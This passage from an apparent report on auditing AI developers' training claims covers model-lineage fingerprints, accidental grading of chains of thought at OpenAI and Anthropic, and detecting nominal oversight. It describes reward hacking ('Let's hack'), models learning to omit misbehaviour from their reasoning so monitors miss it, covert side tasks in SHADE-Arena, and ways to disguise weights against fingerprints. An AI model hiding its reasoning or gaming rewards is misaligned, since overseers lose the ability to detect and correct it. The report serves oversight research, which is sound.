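Even so, the case is encouraging for auditors. Someone with no access to the weights or training records recovered the substance of a document that shaped the model's post-training, and the developer confirmed it. But the method works only if the model has memorized the text closely enough to write it out, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that the developer didn't use a document.

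### Where the label came from

Even a perfect membership test could show only that the developer trained on an example and, for a preference pair, which answer the data marked as preferred. It could show the preference because swapping the two answers reverses the sign of PREMIA's score. It couldn't show who or what chose that answer, because judges who prefer the same answer produce identical pairs.

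Similarly, the recovery of the character document and Askell's confirmation show that Claude was trained on the text, but not whether any grader used it to rank Claude's answers. InfoQ lists such ranking as one use of the later constitution.

A canary in a batch of human preference labels could likewise prove that the developer trained on that batch, but it couldn't show whether the people paid to compare the answers had read them or asked a chatbot to choose.

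## Can an auditor trace which model another was built from?

An auditor needs the right starting model to tell what training changed from weight differences, activation differences or log-ratios. Suppose a weight is 0.52 in the finished model, 0.50 in its true base and −0.30 in an unrelated model of the same architecture. Subtracting the true base gives 0.02, the effect of training, while subtracting the unrelated model gives 0.82, nearly all of which comes from choosing the wrong base.

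An auditor who doubts the developer's account has to establish the model's *lineage* first. Researchers do this with *fingerprints*, features of a model's weights, activations or outputs that tend to survive further training and differ between unrelated models.

### Fingerprints in the weights

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use the way the size of the weights varies from layer to layer. For each weight matrix $W$ with singular values $\sigma_i$, they compute

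$$t(W)=\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(W^\top W)}=\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each layer has seven main matrices, so a model has seven sequences of sizes, one for each type of matrix, with one entry per layer. If two models have different numbers of layers, the researchers stretch the shorter sequences by interpolation. They then correlate each sequence with its counterpart in the other model and average the seven results to get a score called Trace. Sizes of 10, 12 and 11 in three layers correlate perfectly with sizes of 20, 24 and 22, because doubling every size doesn't change the correlation.

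Trace was tested on 57 pairs of models, then tested again after a little random noise was added to the weights. The 20 pairs that shared a base all scored at least 0.997, and no other pair scored above 0.930, so Trace separated the two groups perfectly. Two older weight-based methods also did this, which suggests that recognizing a shared base from the weights is fairly easy.

Looser relationships, such as those between models of different sizes in one series, are harder to detect. Trace distinguished these pairs from unrelated models with an AUC of 0.850, but some of their scores were fragile. The noise reduced the score for two Gemma models from 0.62 to 0.03, while it barely changed the scores for models that share a base.

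Weight-based methods seem more likely to miss a real relationship than to report a false one. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods. At a threshold of 0.5, neither matched any unrelated models, but one missed 8% of the related pairs and the other missed 6%.

A developer could also disguise the weights. Doubling the matrix that produces a layer's attention values and halving the matrix that reads them changes the scale of both matrices but not the model's outputs. Rescaling each layer by a different amount would probably lower the Trace score. Chen and colleagues tested robustness to ordinary modifications, but not to deliberate evasion of this kind.

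### Fingerprints in the activations

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, base their fingerprint on how a model processes harmful requests. They run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through the model and record the activations at the last token of each prompt. In each layer $\ell$, they subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length 1:

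$$v_\ell=\frac{a_\ell-b_\ell}{\|a_\ell-b_\ell\|}$$

$a_\ell$ is the harmful average and $b_\ell$ is the harmless average. The researchers average the vectors $v_\ell$ over the middle 90% of layers to get a single *refusal vector* for each model, then compare two models by the cosine similarity of their refusal vectors.

Xu and Sheng tried to match 76 derived models to six base families and got all 76 right, which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. The correct family was always among the six choices. When it might not be, they suggest rejecting any match that scores below 0.2. That threshold is well above the scores of unrelated models, since no pair among the eight they compared scored above 0.031.

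Even if unrelated models represented refusal in similar ways, their refusal vectors would probably have a cosine similarity near zero, as random directions do, because training arranges each model's activation coordinates arbitrarily. Fine-tuning mostly keeps that arrangement, so a descendant's refusal vector still matches its base model's.

This creates a weakness, because someone can reorder the hidden dimensions without retraining. Tang and colleagues describe how to do this consistently throughout a network. The reordering leaves the outputs unchanged, but it would shuffle the entries of the refusal vector, and the vector's similarity to the original would probably fall close to zero.

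Other methods avoid the problem by measuring how similar a model's activations for different prompts are to one another, which doesn't depend on the order of the coordinates. But they tend to find relationships that don't exist. Tang and colleagues tested three of them on 672 pairs of unrelated models with a threshold of 0.5, and the methods wrongly classed 71%, 98% and 100% of the pairs as related. A higher threshold would help, but for at least one method the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlap.

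Part of the cause is statistical. With 200 prompts and 8,192 dimensions, even two sets of random numbers had a similarity of 0.976. A correction lowered that to 0.001, but with it, seven unrelated models still averaged 0.69. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training on similar text seems to make models organize it in similar ways. Tang and colleagues' own fingerprint instead measures how much each layer changes the activations. It made no errors on the same models, but nobody else has tested it yet.

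### Fingerprints in the outputs

An auditor without the suspect model's weights has to rely on what it writes. *Stemma*, a method from Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, looks for shared mistakes, much as a teacher might detect copying in an exam. It has four steps:

1. The auditor gives the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, rotating the four options so that each appears under every letter.
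2. The auditor keeps questions on which the source consistently and confidently picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely picks.
3. The auditor ranks these questions by the same criteria and puts the best 40 to the suspect model, again in all four rotations.
4. The score is the share of the 160 responses that match the source's choice.

In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B and its instruction-tuned version agreed on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model from the later Qwen3 series agreed with Qwen 2.5 7B on 10. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version agreed with Qwen 2.5 7B on 32 and the unrelated model on 21, so the selected questions separated the two much more clearly.

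Across 770 model pairs, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related models at a 1% false-positive rate. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. In a separate test with varied system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings, it detected 93.5%.

At the 1% threshold, a match has a likelihood ratio of about 88. This raises an auditor's confidence from 50% to 99%, or from 1% to about 47% if the suspect was one of 100 equally likely models. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the sole basis for an accusation. They also assume that the developer isn't trying to evade the test, for example by training the model to answer such questions differently.

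### Shared data can look like descent

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), another output-based method, gives each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and lists the 20 tokens the model ranks highest to come next. The main tests take these rankings from a layer near the end of the network, though the final outputs work at least as well. For each prompt, the score is the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number on either list, so two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens score 10/30, or 0.33.

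They averaged these scores over all the prompts. They also calculated a corrected score by subtracting the overlap between answers to different prompts, since some tokens are common whatever the prompt.

| Relationship | Score | Corrected | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Base and its fine-tuned version | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes in one family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
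| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The models in the top row come from Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that were trained on the same text but share no weights. They resembled one another more than the fine-tuned models resembled their own base models. An auditor who took a score of 0.48 as proof that one model was built from another would wrongly accuse a developer who had only used the same data.

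Models that other organizations trained on the same collection of text also had corrected scores well above those of unrelated models, even when the tokenizer or architecture differed. The resemblance therefore isn't specific to one developer's methods.

The order of the top two rows is uncertain, since each has only three pairs and the correction nearly closes the gap. The fine-tuned models were also unusual, because all three were R1 distillations, Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on examples from its own systems. By contrast, two Qwen base models scored 0.76 and 0.81 with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. A score around 0.8 is therefore good evidence of descent, while one between 0.3 and 0.5 could come from heavy fine-tuning or from shared data.

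Wu and colleagues used TokenPrint to search 33 candidates for the bases of five R1 distillations. The correct base always ranked in the top two but came first only once. In two cases, the instruction-tuned version of the same base ranked higher. TokenPrint is therefore more useful for narrowing down the candidates than for identifying the exact parent.

### How fingerprints hold up after changes

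Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, merging combines the weights of two or more models, and pruning removes some weights. The table gives the similarity between original and modified models, as measured by three of the methods. Their scales differ, so each score should be judged by how far it stays above the same method's score in the bottom row.

| Change | Trace | Refusal vector | TokenPrint |
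|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.000 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.997–1.000 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Merging | 1.000 | 0.67–0.79 | not tested |
| Pruning | 1.000 | about 0.30 | not tested |
| Distillation | 0.999 | about 0.57 | 0.26–0.57 |
| Unrelated models | 0.03–0.62 | near 0 | 0.22 on average |

Trace is the most stable, though its merging test was easy because both merged models came from the same base. The pruning and distillation figures for refusal vectors come from comparisons with a quantized copy of the base. TokenPrint is the only method in the table whose scores for true descendants come close to those of unrelated models.

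### Reflection 70B

Outsiders have already used such comparisons in public disputes. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, the head of the software company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, which he described as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to notice and correct its own mistakes. He claimed scores close to those of the best commercial models, but independent testers couldn't reproduce them. Users of a Reddit forum compared the released weights with Meta's and reported that the model was closer to the older Llama 3, with changes that looked like LoRA fine-tuning.

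Comparing weights is especially informative when a model was fine-tuned with LoRA. If the LoRA update has rank 16, for example, subtracting the true base's weights leaves at most 16 nonzero singular values in each matrix, apart from rounding. Subtracting any other base's weights would usually leave hundreds or thousands. An auditor who found such a low-rank difference would have strong evidence of both the base and the use of LoRA.

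However, Shumer blamed a faulty upload, and the uploaded weights couldn't show whether he had a better model that he had trained as described. In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published weights, data and code, which people needed to check the training method. He also published test scores, several of which were lower than originally claimed.

### Pangu Pro MoE

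The second dispute shows that a high correlation can be misleading when nobody knows how common such correlations are. In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues, claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model by converting Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative subnetworks and uses only a few for each token. The paper's main evidence was that the standard deviations of the attention weights, measured layer by layer, had an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models.

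Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim. It said it hadn't built Pangu by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the license terms of the open-source code it used.

Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the statistic is weak evidence of descent. They applied the same method to 27 pairs of unrelated models, and five pairs scored above 0.927. Llama 2 7B and a DeepSeek model reached 0.956, while two Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes scored 0.813. Even if every true descendant scored at least 0.927, a score that high would be only about 5.4 times (27/5) as likely for a descendant as for an unrelated model, which would raise an auditor's confidence from 50% to 84%. This estimate is rough because the 27 pairs involve only eight models.

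The score of 0.927 was also low for a descendant, since all 20 of Chen and colleagues' pairs of models that shared a base scored at least 0.997 on this measure. Converting a model to a mixture of experts and training it much further might reduce the correlation, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether Huawei used Qwen.

### Identifying a teacher

A distilled model gets its starting weights from a base model and its training examples from a teacher model. Weight fingerprints identify the base model. For example, Trace gave the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation a score of 0.999 with its Qwen base, although the training examples came from DeepSeek.

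To look for the teacher's influence, Wu and colleagues compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, a relative of the R1 model whose outputs trained the distillations. They could query V3 only through its public interface, so they sampled the first token of its answer 24 times for each prompt. They measured how often each model's most likely first token matched V3's.

The four distilled models agreed with V3 on 77% to 85% of prompts. But Qwen3 8B and 14B, which aren't R1 distillations, agreed on 86%. Randomly labeling four of the 13 models as "students" would produce a difference as large as the observed one about 13% of the time. The researchers think similar training data at Chinese companies explains much of the agreement.

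Comparing the same model before and after distillation gave a more encouraging result. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with V3 on 69% of prompts, and the version distilled from R1 agreed on 79%. An auditor could repeat this comparison with several candidate teachers to see which one the student had moved toward. But this is only one pair, and training on examples from another good teacher might have raised the agreement just as much, because many of the prompts have a single correct answer.

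Students of the same teacher don't closely resemble one another either. The four R1 distillations built on Qwen models averaged a TokenPrint score of 0.27 with each other, only slightly above the 0.22 for unrelated models, and their related bases may account for the difference. A student may copy its teacher's habits, but to identify the teacher, an auditor would need to find copied habits that other possible teachers lack. The teacher's owner would have a much better test if they had watermarked its outputs in advance.

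### From lineage to method

If the weights are available, an auditor can establish a model's base more reliably than anything else about its training. Several methods agree on the base, and the best of them clearly separate its descendants from other models. But these fingerprints stay stable through later training, so they are nearly useless for identifying what that training was. For example, Trace gave almost the same score to all of Chen and colleagues' shared-base models, which had gone through SFT, DPO, PPO and other reinforcement learning.

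Chen and colleagues propose a second measure, *subspace alignment*, to distinguish these methods. It compares the main output directions of each matrix before and after training, focusing on those that match least. A score of 1 means no rotation. The score does change with the amount of training. It was 0.976 when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of a dataset and 0.889 when they used the full dataset.

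Its ability to identify the training algorithm is much less convincing. Three versions of Qwen3 14B scored 0.360 and 0.358 after two kinds of SFT and 0.356 after reinforcement learning. A different Qwen model scored 0.357 after being quantized to 4 bits with no training. Tülu 3 8B scored 0.783 after SFT, 0.783 after DPO and 0.787 after the final reinforcement learning stage. An auditor could be almost certain that all three Tülu checkpoints came from Llama 3.1 8B and still be unable to tell from these scores which training each had received.

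## Accidental grading of chains of thought: what behavior did and did not show

Researchers comparing the Tülu checkpoints know which training each one received, but with the leading commercial models, outsiders usually have only the developer's word. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had mistakenly let graders read the private reasoning of models in training, which they had meant to avoid. These disclosures give auditors a rare chance to test their methods on a known departure from declared practice, by checking whether anything about the models revealed it.

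### Why developers avoid grading the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its thinking in ordinary language, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers or acts. This text is useful for oversight because models often state their intentions in it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor the chains of thought of a reasoning model during training on coding tasks. The model sometimes cheated on the tests, and could state its intention as openly as "Let's hack". The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions.

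The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The model cheated less often but didn't stop, and the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on chains of thought.

GRPO could teach a model to leave cheating out of its reasoning. Suppose four attempts at a coding task cheat in the same way, and one of them mentions the cheating in its reasoning. If the grader sees only the final code, all four score 1 and the rewards don't change the model. If the grader also reads the reasoning and gives the attempt that mentions cheating a 0, that attempt has an advantage of −1.73 and the others have 0.58 each, so training makes the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it.

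GRPO ignores the scale of the scores, so the advantages would be the same if the grader had taken only 0.01 off the candid attempt's score. If the answers in a group are otherwise alike, a grader that reads the reasoning can strongly affect training even when the reasoning changes its scores only slightly.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI shared a draft of its disclosure with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect training on chains of thought and used it to scan past training runs. The scan showed that some language-model graders had read recent models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, the complete records of the model's attempts at tasks. The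 error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

OpenAI checked whether this had done any harm by comparing graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders that couldn't read the reasoning and had slightly different prompts.

OpenAI also measured *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, such as whether it will cause harm. It used a score from an earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, that combines results from a suite of tests. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found no effect on the score, but it didn't rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking. A rerun is the most direct evidence of what a model would have been like without the error, although a single rerun can't distinguish a small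 effect from normal variation between training runs.

In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately trained on chains of thought and found that various amounts of this training didn't change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments trained on more samples than the error had affected in any released model.

Other behavioral evidence available before the disclosure gave little reason for suspicion. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which models must follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. When the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2%. However, the test measures whether a model can change its reasoning on request, and a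 model that fails it could still have learned to leave certain things out unprompted.

Even specialists wrongly inferred from one model's behavior how OpenAI had trained its successors. Redwood Research's earlier post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping this kind of pressure off its models' reasoning. It cited how openly o3, an older OpenAI model, described its intent to misbehave. Redwood had also heard that OpenAI staff were working hard to prevent such training.

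### Effects too small to measure

Redwood Research estimates that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The results make a large, obvious effect unlikely. The remaining concern is mostly about effects that these tests could miss.

The comparison of graders, for example, isn't very sensitive. Redwood supposes that two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree on 3% of trajectories because their prompts differ. An auditor would then need about 5,300 trajectories in each comparison to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 3% disagreement from 4% at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 3% from 3.1% would take about 460,000. Even 460,000 wouldn't be enough if the normal rate of disagreement varied with the choice of prompts.

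Redwood also describes a narrower kind of damage. Suppose that in 0.1% of the trajectories the faulty grader scored, the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of seeking power, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. The model might learn not to mention the goal while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same, so the monitorability score wouldn't change. Redwood multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% to find the share of all trajectories involved, but prints the answer as $1.5\times10^{-4}$. The correct product is

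$$0.015\times0.001=1.5\times10^{-5}$$

That is about one trajectory in 67,000, not one in 6,700.

The mistake affects a later step in the argument. Redwood says that OpenAI may use so much reinforcement learning that even $1.5\times10^{-4}$ of it would exceed the amount in almost any study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. That fraction is correct for another of Redwood's cases, in which reading the reasoning changes 1% of the faulty grader's scores. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, this would affect up to 1.5 billion tokens in that case and 150 million in the power-seeking example, where 0.1% of the scores change. The corrected figure for the power-seeking example is therefore a tenth of Redwood's, but 150 million tokens could still be enough to matter.

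Outsiders can't settle this because the scale of the training is commercially sensitive. Redwood also has to assume that a weak effect on many trajectories adds up to the same change as a strong effect on proportionally fewer. OpenAI's experiments address the question more directly, but they measured other properties of the reasoning. Training might remove a rare habit of mentioning misaligned goals before it changes more general features of the text.

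An unchanged monitorability score is therefore strong evidence against some kinds of damage but almost none against others. Suppose an auditor starts with a 70% probability that the error had no effect, 20% that it had a large effect, and 10% that it removed only rare admissions. If the score would stay flat 95%, 5% and 90% of the time in those three cases, a flat score changes the probabilities to about 87%, 1% and 12%. The large effect is almost ruled out, while the narrow one is slightly more likely than before. OpenAI's behavioral results could mean either that the error was harmless or that the tests weren't sensitive enough to detect the harm.

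Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the training made the models suppress concerning thoughts. Even if it did, Redwood expects the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The greater harm would be losing early evidence of misalignment, and later models trained on these models' outputs might also learn to suppress such thoughts.

An auditor could better test for the narrow effect by adding mentions of power-seeking to the reasoning, leaving the rest of each trajectory unchanged, and seeing whether the score drops. Random sampling could miss the effect, because in Redwood Research's example, a random sample of 1,000 trajectories from the faulty grader would have a 37% chance of containing no mention of power-seeking. Redwood proposes a general version of this test, which changes the reasoning in random trajectories. But the auditor would need access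 to the grader, not just the finished model.

### How far to trust the developer's account

Redwood judges OpenAI's post at three levels of trust. If readers assume that whatever they don't know would support OpenAI's conclusion, the post looks very reasonable. If they ignore claims without evidence, it looks a bit weaker, and this is closest to Redwood's own assessment. If they assume that OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure them, the post is "absolutely not convincing".

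OpenAI staff told Redwood, for example, that they considered the power-seeking scenario unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. That statement counts in OpenAI's favor under the first standard but doesn't count under the other two.

An auditor who doubts a developer's claim about oversight will often need to apply the strictest standard. The 1.5% figure, the comparison of graders and the rerun all come from OpenAI, so none is independent evidence of OpenAI's honesty. Outside review improved the post, because OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing it. A developer that discloses its own embarrassing error is probably not hiding everything it can, but this is a judgment about the company, not evidence from the model.

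### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed a similar error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the code that computed the reward could read the chain of thought, and in some cases preference models could too. The affected episodes involved office work, using a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood gives the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic gives it only in its discussion of Mythos Preview.

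A separate error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. According to Redwood Research, it exposed the model's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, when even a few samples might affect the finished model's behavior. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, but apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to prevent it, so an auditor can't treat that case as a departure from a declared practice in the same way.

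Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the 8% error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test, it replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model solved mathematics problems just as well. This suggests that the model's choice of words doesn't carry hidden information, but the test can't show whether the reasoning leaves things out.

Mythos Preview's result on SHADE-Arena, where a model has to carry out a side task without a monitor noticing, could be a trace of the accidental grading. Earlier models almost never succeeded when they wrote long chains of thought, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. But on another test of secrecy, in which an investigator tries to extract a password, Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview.

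Comparing the two models can't show whether the error caused the difference, because the error affected both. Mythos Preview is also much more capable, which could explain the higher score by itself. Anthropic describes other possible influences on its reasoning. The company began by training the model on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, and the oldest models in that line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters that could read chains of thought also selected some of the SFT data. Mythos Preview's visible answers also sometimes contain text that resembles its private reasoning, so ordinary grading of those answers could change how it reasons.

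The best control would be a version of Mythos Preview trained without the error. Without one, an auditor could compare the three areas where the error occurred with areas where it did not. If the model's reasoning had become less candid on office tasks than on ordinary programming, and an unaffected earlier model showed no such gap, the error would be a more likely cause. Finding no gap would be harder to interpret, because a habit learned on office tasks might spread to programming.

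### How inspection could find the error

An auditor who can see the graders' inputs doesn't have to infer the error from behavior. Redwood argues that checking 100 random inputs to Anthropic's reward functions would probably have revealed the 8% error, if the auditor knew to look for chains of thought.

Anthropic later disclosed another exposure in its August 2026 risk report. According to a news article on Webull, the company estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The table gives the chance of finding each error by inspecting random grader inputs, assuming the inspector recognizes every exposed chain of thought.

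| Error | Share exposed | Chance of finding it in 100 inputs | Inputs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | at least 2.7% | at least 94% | 110 or fewer |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | under 1% | about 30,000 or more |

A single exposed input proves the error, which none of the behavioral tests comes close to doing. But inspection gets harder as errors get rarer. Anthropic's new controls aim to keep exposure below 0.1%, and even at 0.1% an inspector would need to check about 3,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of finding an example. An automated scan like OpenAI's is better suited to errors that rare.

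Redwood estimates that noticing Anthropic's larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours, and that building a process to catch most such errors before training would take a couple of weeks. It admits that it is speculating about how Anthropic works.

Reviews of stored records have also uncovered other kinds of error. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that the company noticed only when it did a large retrospective review. Outsiders hear only about errors that a developer found and chose to disclose, so we can't tell from these cases how often unusual behavior first alerts a developer to an error.

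### Other causes and later training

Even a clear decline in monitorability wouldn't prove that a grader had read the reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. Better pre-training and some architecture changes can help it solve problems without writing out its reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more capable models will become harder to monitor.

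Models' control over their chains of thought has risen sharply. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. These figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, so they aren't comparable with GPT-5.4 Thinking's 0.3%. Such a jump could come from graders reading the reasoning or from ordinary training, so an auditor can't infer accidental grading from it alone. Redwood likewise thinks that training on older models' outputs, or on visible answers alone, could plausibly affect monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading did.

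Outsiders can now run some of these tests. OpenAI has released part of its monitorability suite, although some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. It has also added scores to the documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several older models. To use the suite, an auditor needs the actual chain of thought, which developers don't always provide. Anthropic, for instance, shows users automatic summaries of Claude's reasoning.

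Later training might also remove the evidence. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They tried it on models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for three different reasons, including training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in every case. A developer could therefore grade the reasoning, add such a stage, and release a model that scores well on monitorability. The score would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that graders had never read the reasoning.

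## Could an auditor tell a real oversight method from a nominal one?

In the accidental grading cases, graders read text that the developers had meant to keep from them. A developer's account can also be wrong in the opposite way, by describing an oversight method whose verdicts had little effect on the model. No study appears to have tested directly whether an auditor could detect this. AuditBench is similar in form, but the models Sheshadri and colleagues built for it didn't differ in who judged their answers. The best available evidence comes from experiments that measured how particular oversight methods change a model.

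### Partial, ignored and imitated oversight

Suppose a developer says that a debate between two AI systems set the reward for every training answer. The developer may have used debate on only a small share of the answers and a simpler judge, such as a single language model, on the rest. The records would then contain few debate transcripts, and the weights would usually be close to those of a model trained with the simpler judge alone.

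The developer might instead have run a debate on every answer but left the verdicts out of the reward. The debates then couldn't have affected the weights, but an auditor who only counted transcripts would still be satisfied. With the reward log, the auditor could compare answers to the same prompt that got opposite debate verdicts but scored the same on everything else. If their rewards are always equal, the developer ignored the debates. The auditor would also need to confirm that training used the logged rewards, perhaps by replaying some of the updates, as Liu and Sharma do.

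The developer could also have run SFT on answers from another model that really was trained with debate. The new model might then behave much like its teacher, but there would be no debate verdicts on its own answers.

| Practice | Weights and outputs | Verdict records | What training used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small share of the data | Close to the cheap judge's model | Few | Mostly the cheap judge's labels |
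| Run but ignored | No different from the cheap judge's model | Complete | Only the cheap judge's labels |
| Imitation | May resemble a debate-trained model | None for this model's answers | Another model's answers |

### Why the labels set a limit

An oversight method affects the weights through the data and labels it produces, so the method $M$, the labels $L$ and the weights $W$ form a chain:

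$$M\rightarrow L\rightarrow W$$

Here $L$ includes everything the training algorithm receives, such as the answers and their scores. The rest of the recipe has to be the same under both methods. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

$$I(M;W)\le I(M;L)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The weights can't contain more information about the method than the labels do.

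The same limit applies to likelihood ratios. For two methods $M_1$ and $M_2$,

$$\frac{P(W\mid M_1)}{P(W\mid M_2)}=\sum_L P(L\mid W,M_2)\,\frac{P(L\mid M_1)}{P(L\mid M_2)}$$

The right side is a weighted average of the likelihood ratios of all the label sets that could have led to these model weights. An average can't exceed its largest term, so no test on the model's weights or outputs can give stronger evidence for a method than the label set with the largest ratio would.

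Suppose the real method prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time and the nominal one does so 60% of the time. The label "A" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, in favor of the real method. If the auditor sees only the trained model, which favors A with probability 80% if the label was A and 20% if it was B, a model that favors A has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.56, or about 1.3.

If two methods always give the same verdicts, the ratio is 1 and an auditor can't tell them apart, even if one method's judge is much more careful. This is plausible when judges compare two answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models often pick the right answer while giving a flawed critique.

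### Counting the labels that change

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 comparisons, and the costly method would change 4% of the cheap judge's verdicts. Using the costly method on every comparison would change 4,000 labels, while using it on a random 5% would change about 200. To tell full use from 5% coverage, the auditor must distinguish the effect of the other 3,800 labels from the variation between reruns of the same training.

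Those 3,800 changes are easier to detect if they have something in common. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so having different people redo 100,000 comparisons might change about 27,400 verdicts. If each of those changes were equally likely to strengthen or weaken a habit, most would cancel out, and the net effect would typically be about $\sqrt{27{,}400}$, or 166 labels. If all 3,800 changes penalized the same flaw, their net effect would be about 23 times as large. The 200 changes from 5% coverage would hardly exceed the noise, so an auditor would struggle to tell 5% coverage from not using the method at all.

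An oversight method can have a large influence even when its coverage is low. A developer who could predict where the cheap judge goes wrong might get nearly all 4,000 changes from the 5,000 comparisons it sends to the costly method. A claim of full coverage would then be false, but the model would be almost the same as if the claim were true.

The closest existing technique for estimating coverage is *property inference*, which estimates what share of a training set has some property. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. They trained at least 35 comparison models on data with known shares of women and used them to learn how word frequencies in the outputs varied with the share. For Llama 3 models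 trained only to produce the doctors' answers, this method's average error was 7 to 11 percentage points. When the models also learned to produce the patients' words, counting the women in generated conversations gave an error of about 1 point.

In the label example, the share of altered labels differs by 3.8 points between full use and 5% coverage, and this difference lies between those errors. But the share of altered labels would probably be harder to estimate than the share of patients of each sex, because a conversation often contains many clues to a patient's sex, while an altered label only reverses which answer won. The method also relies on knowing the base model. When Huang and colleagues trained comparison models from a different base, the error for answer-only training rose from about 7 points to about 20. Later training may reduce accuracy further, since *Alignment Defends LLMs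 from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) presents alignment training as a defense against such estimates.

### Debate

Some oversight methods give auditors more to look for because they train the model on texts that a simpler judge wouldn't require. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve competition-style math problems. In the baseline, a weaker model read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solution's reward was $r$, the share of favorable votes. In the debate version, the model being trained also wrote a critique of each solution, which the judge read before voting. The critique's reward was $1-r$, so the same network learned to defend solutions and to attack them.

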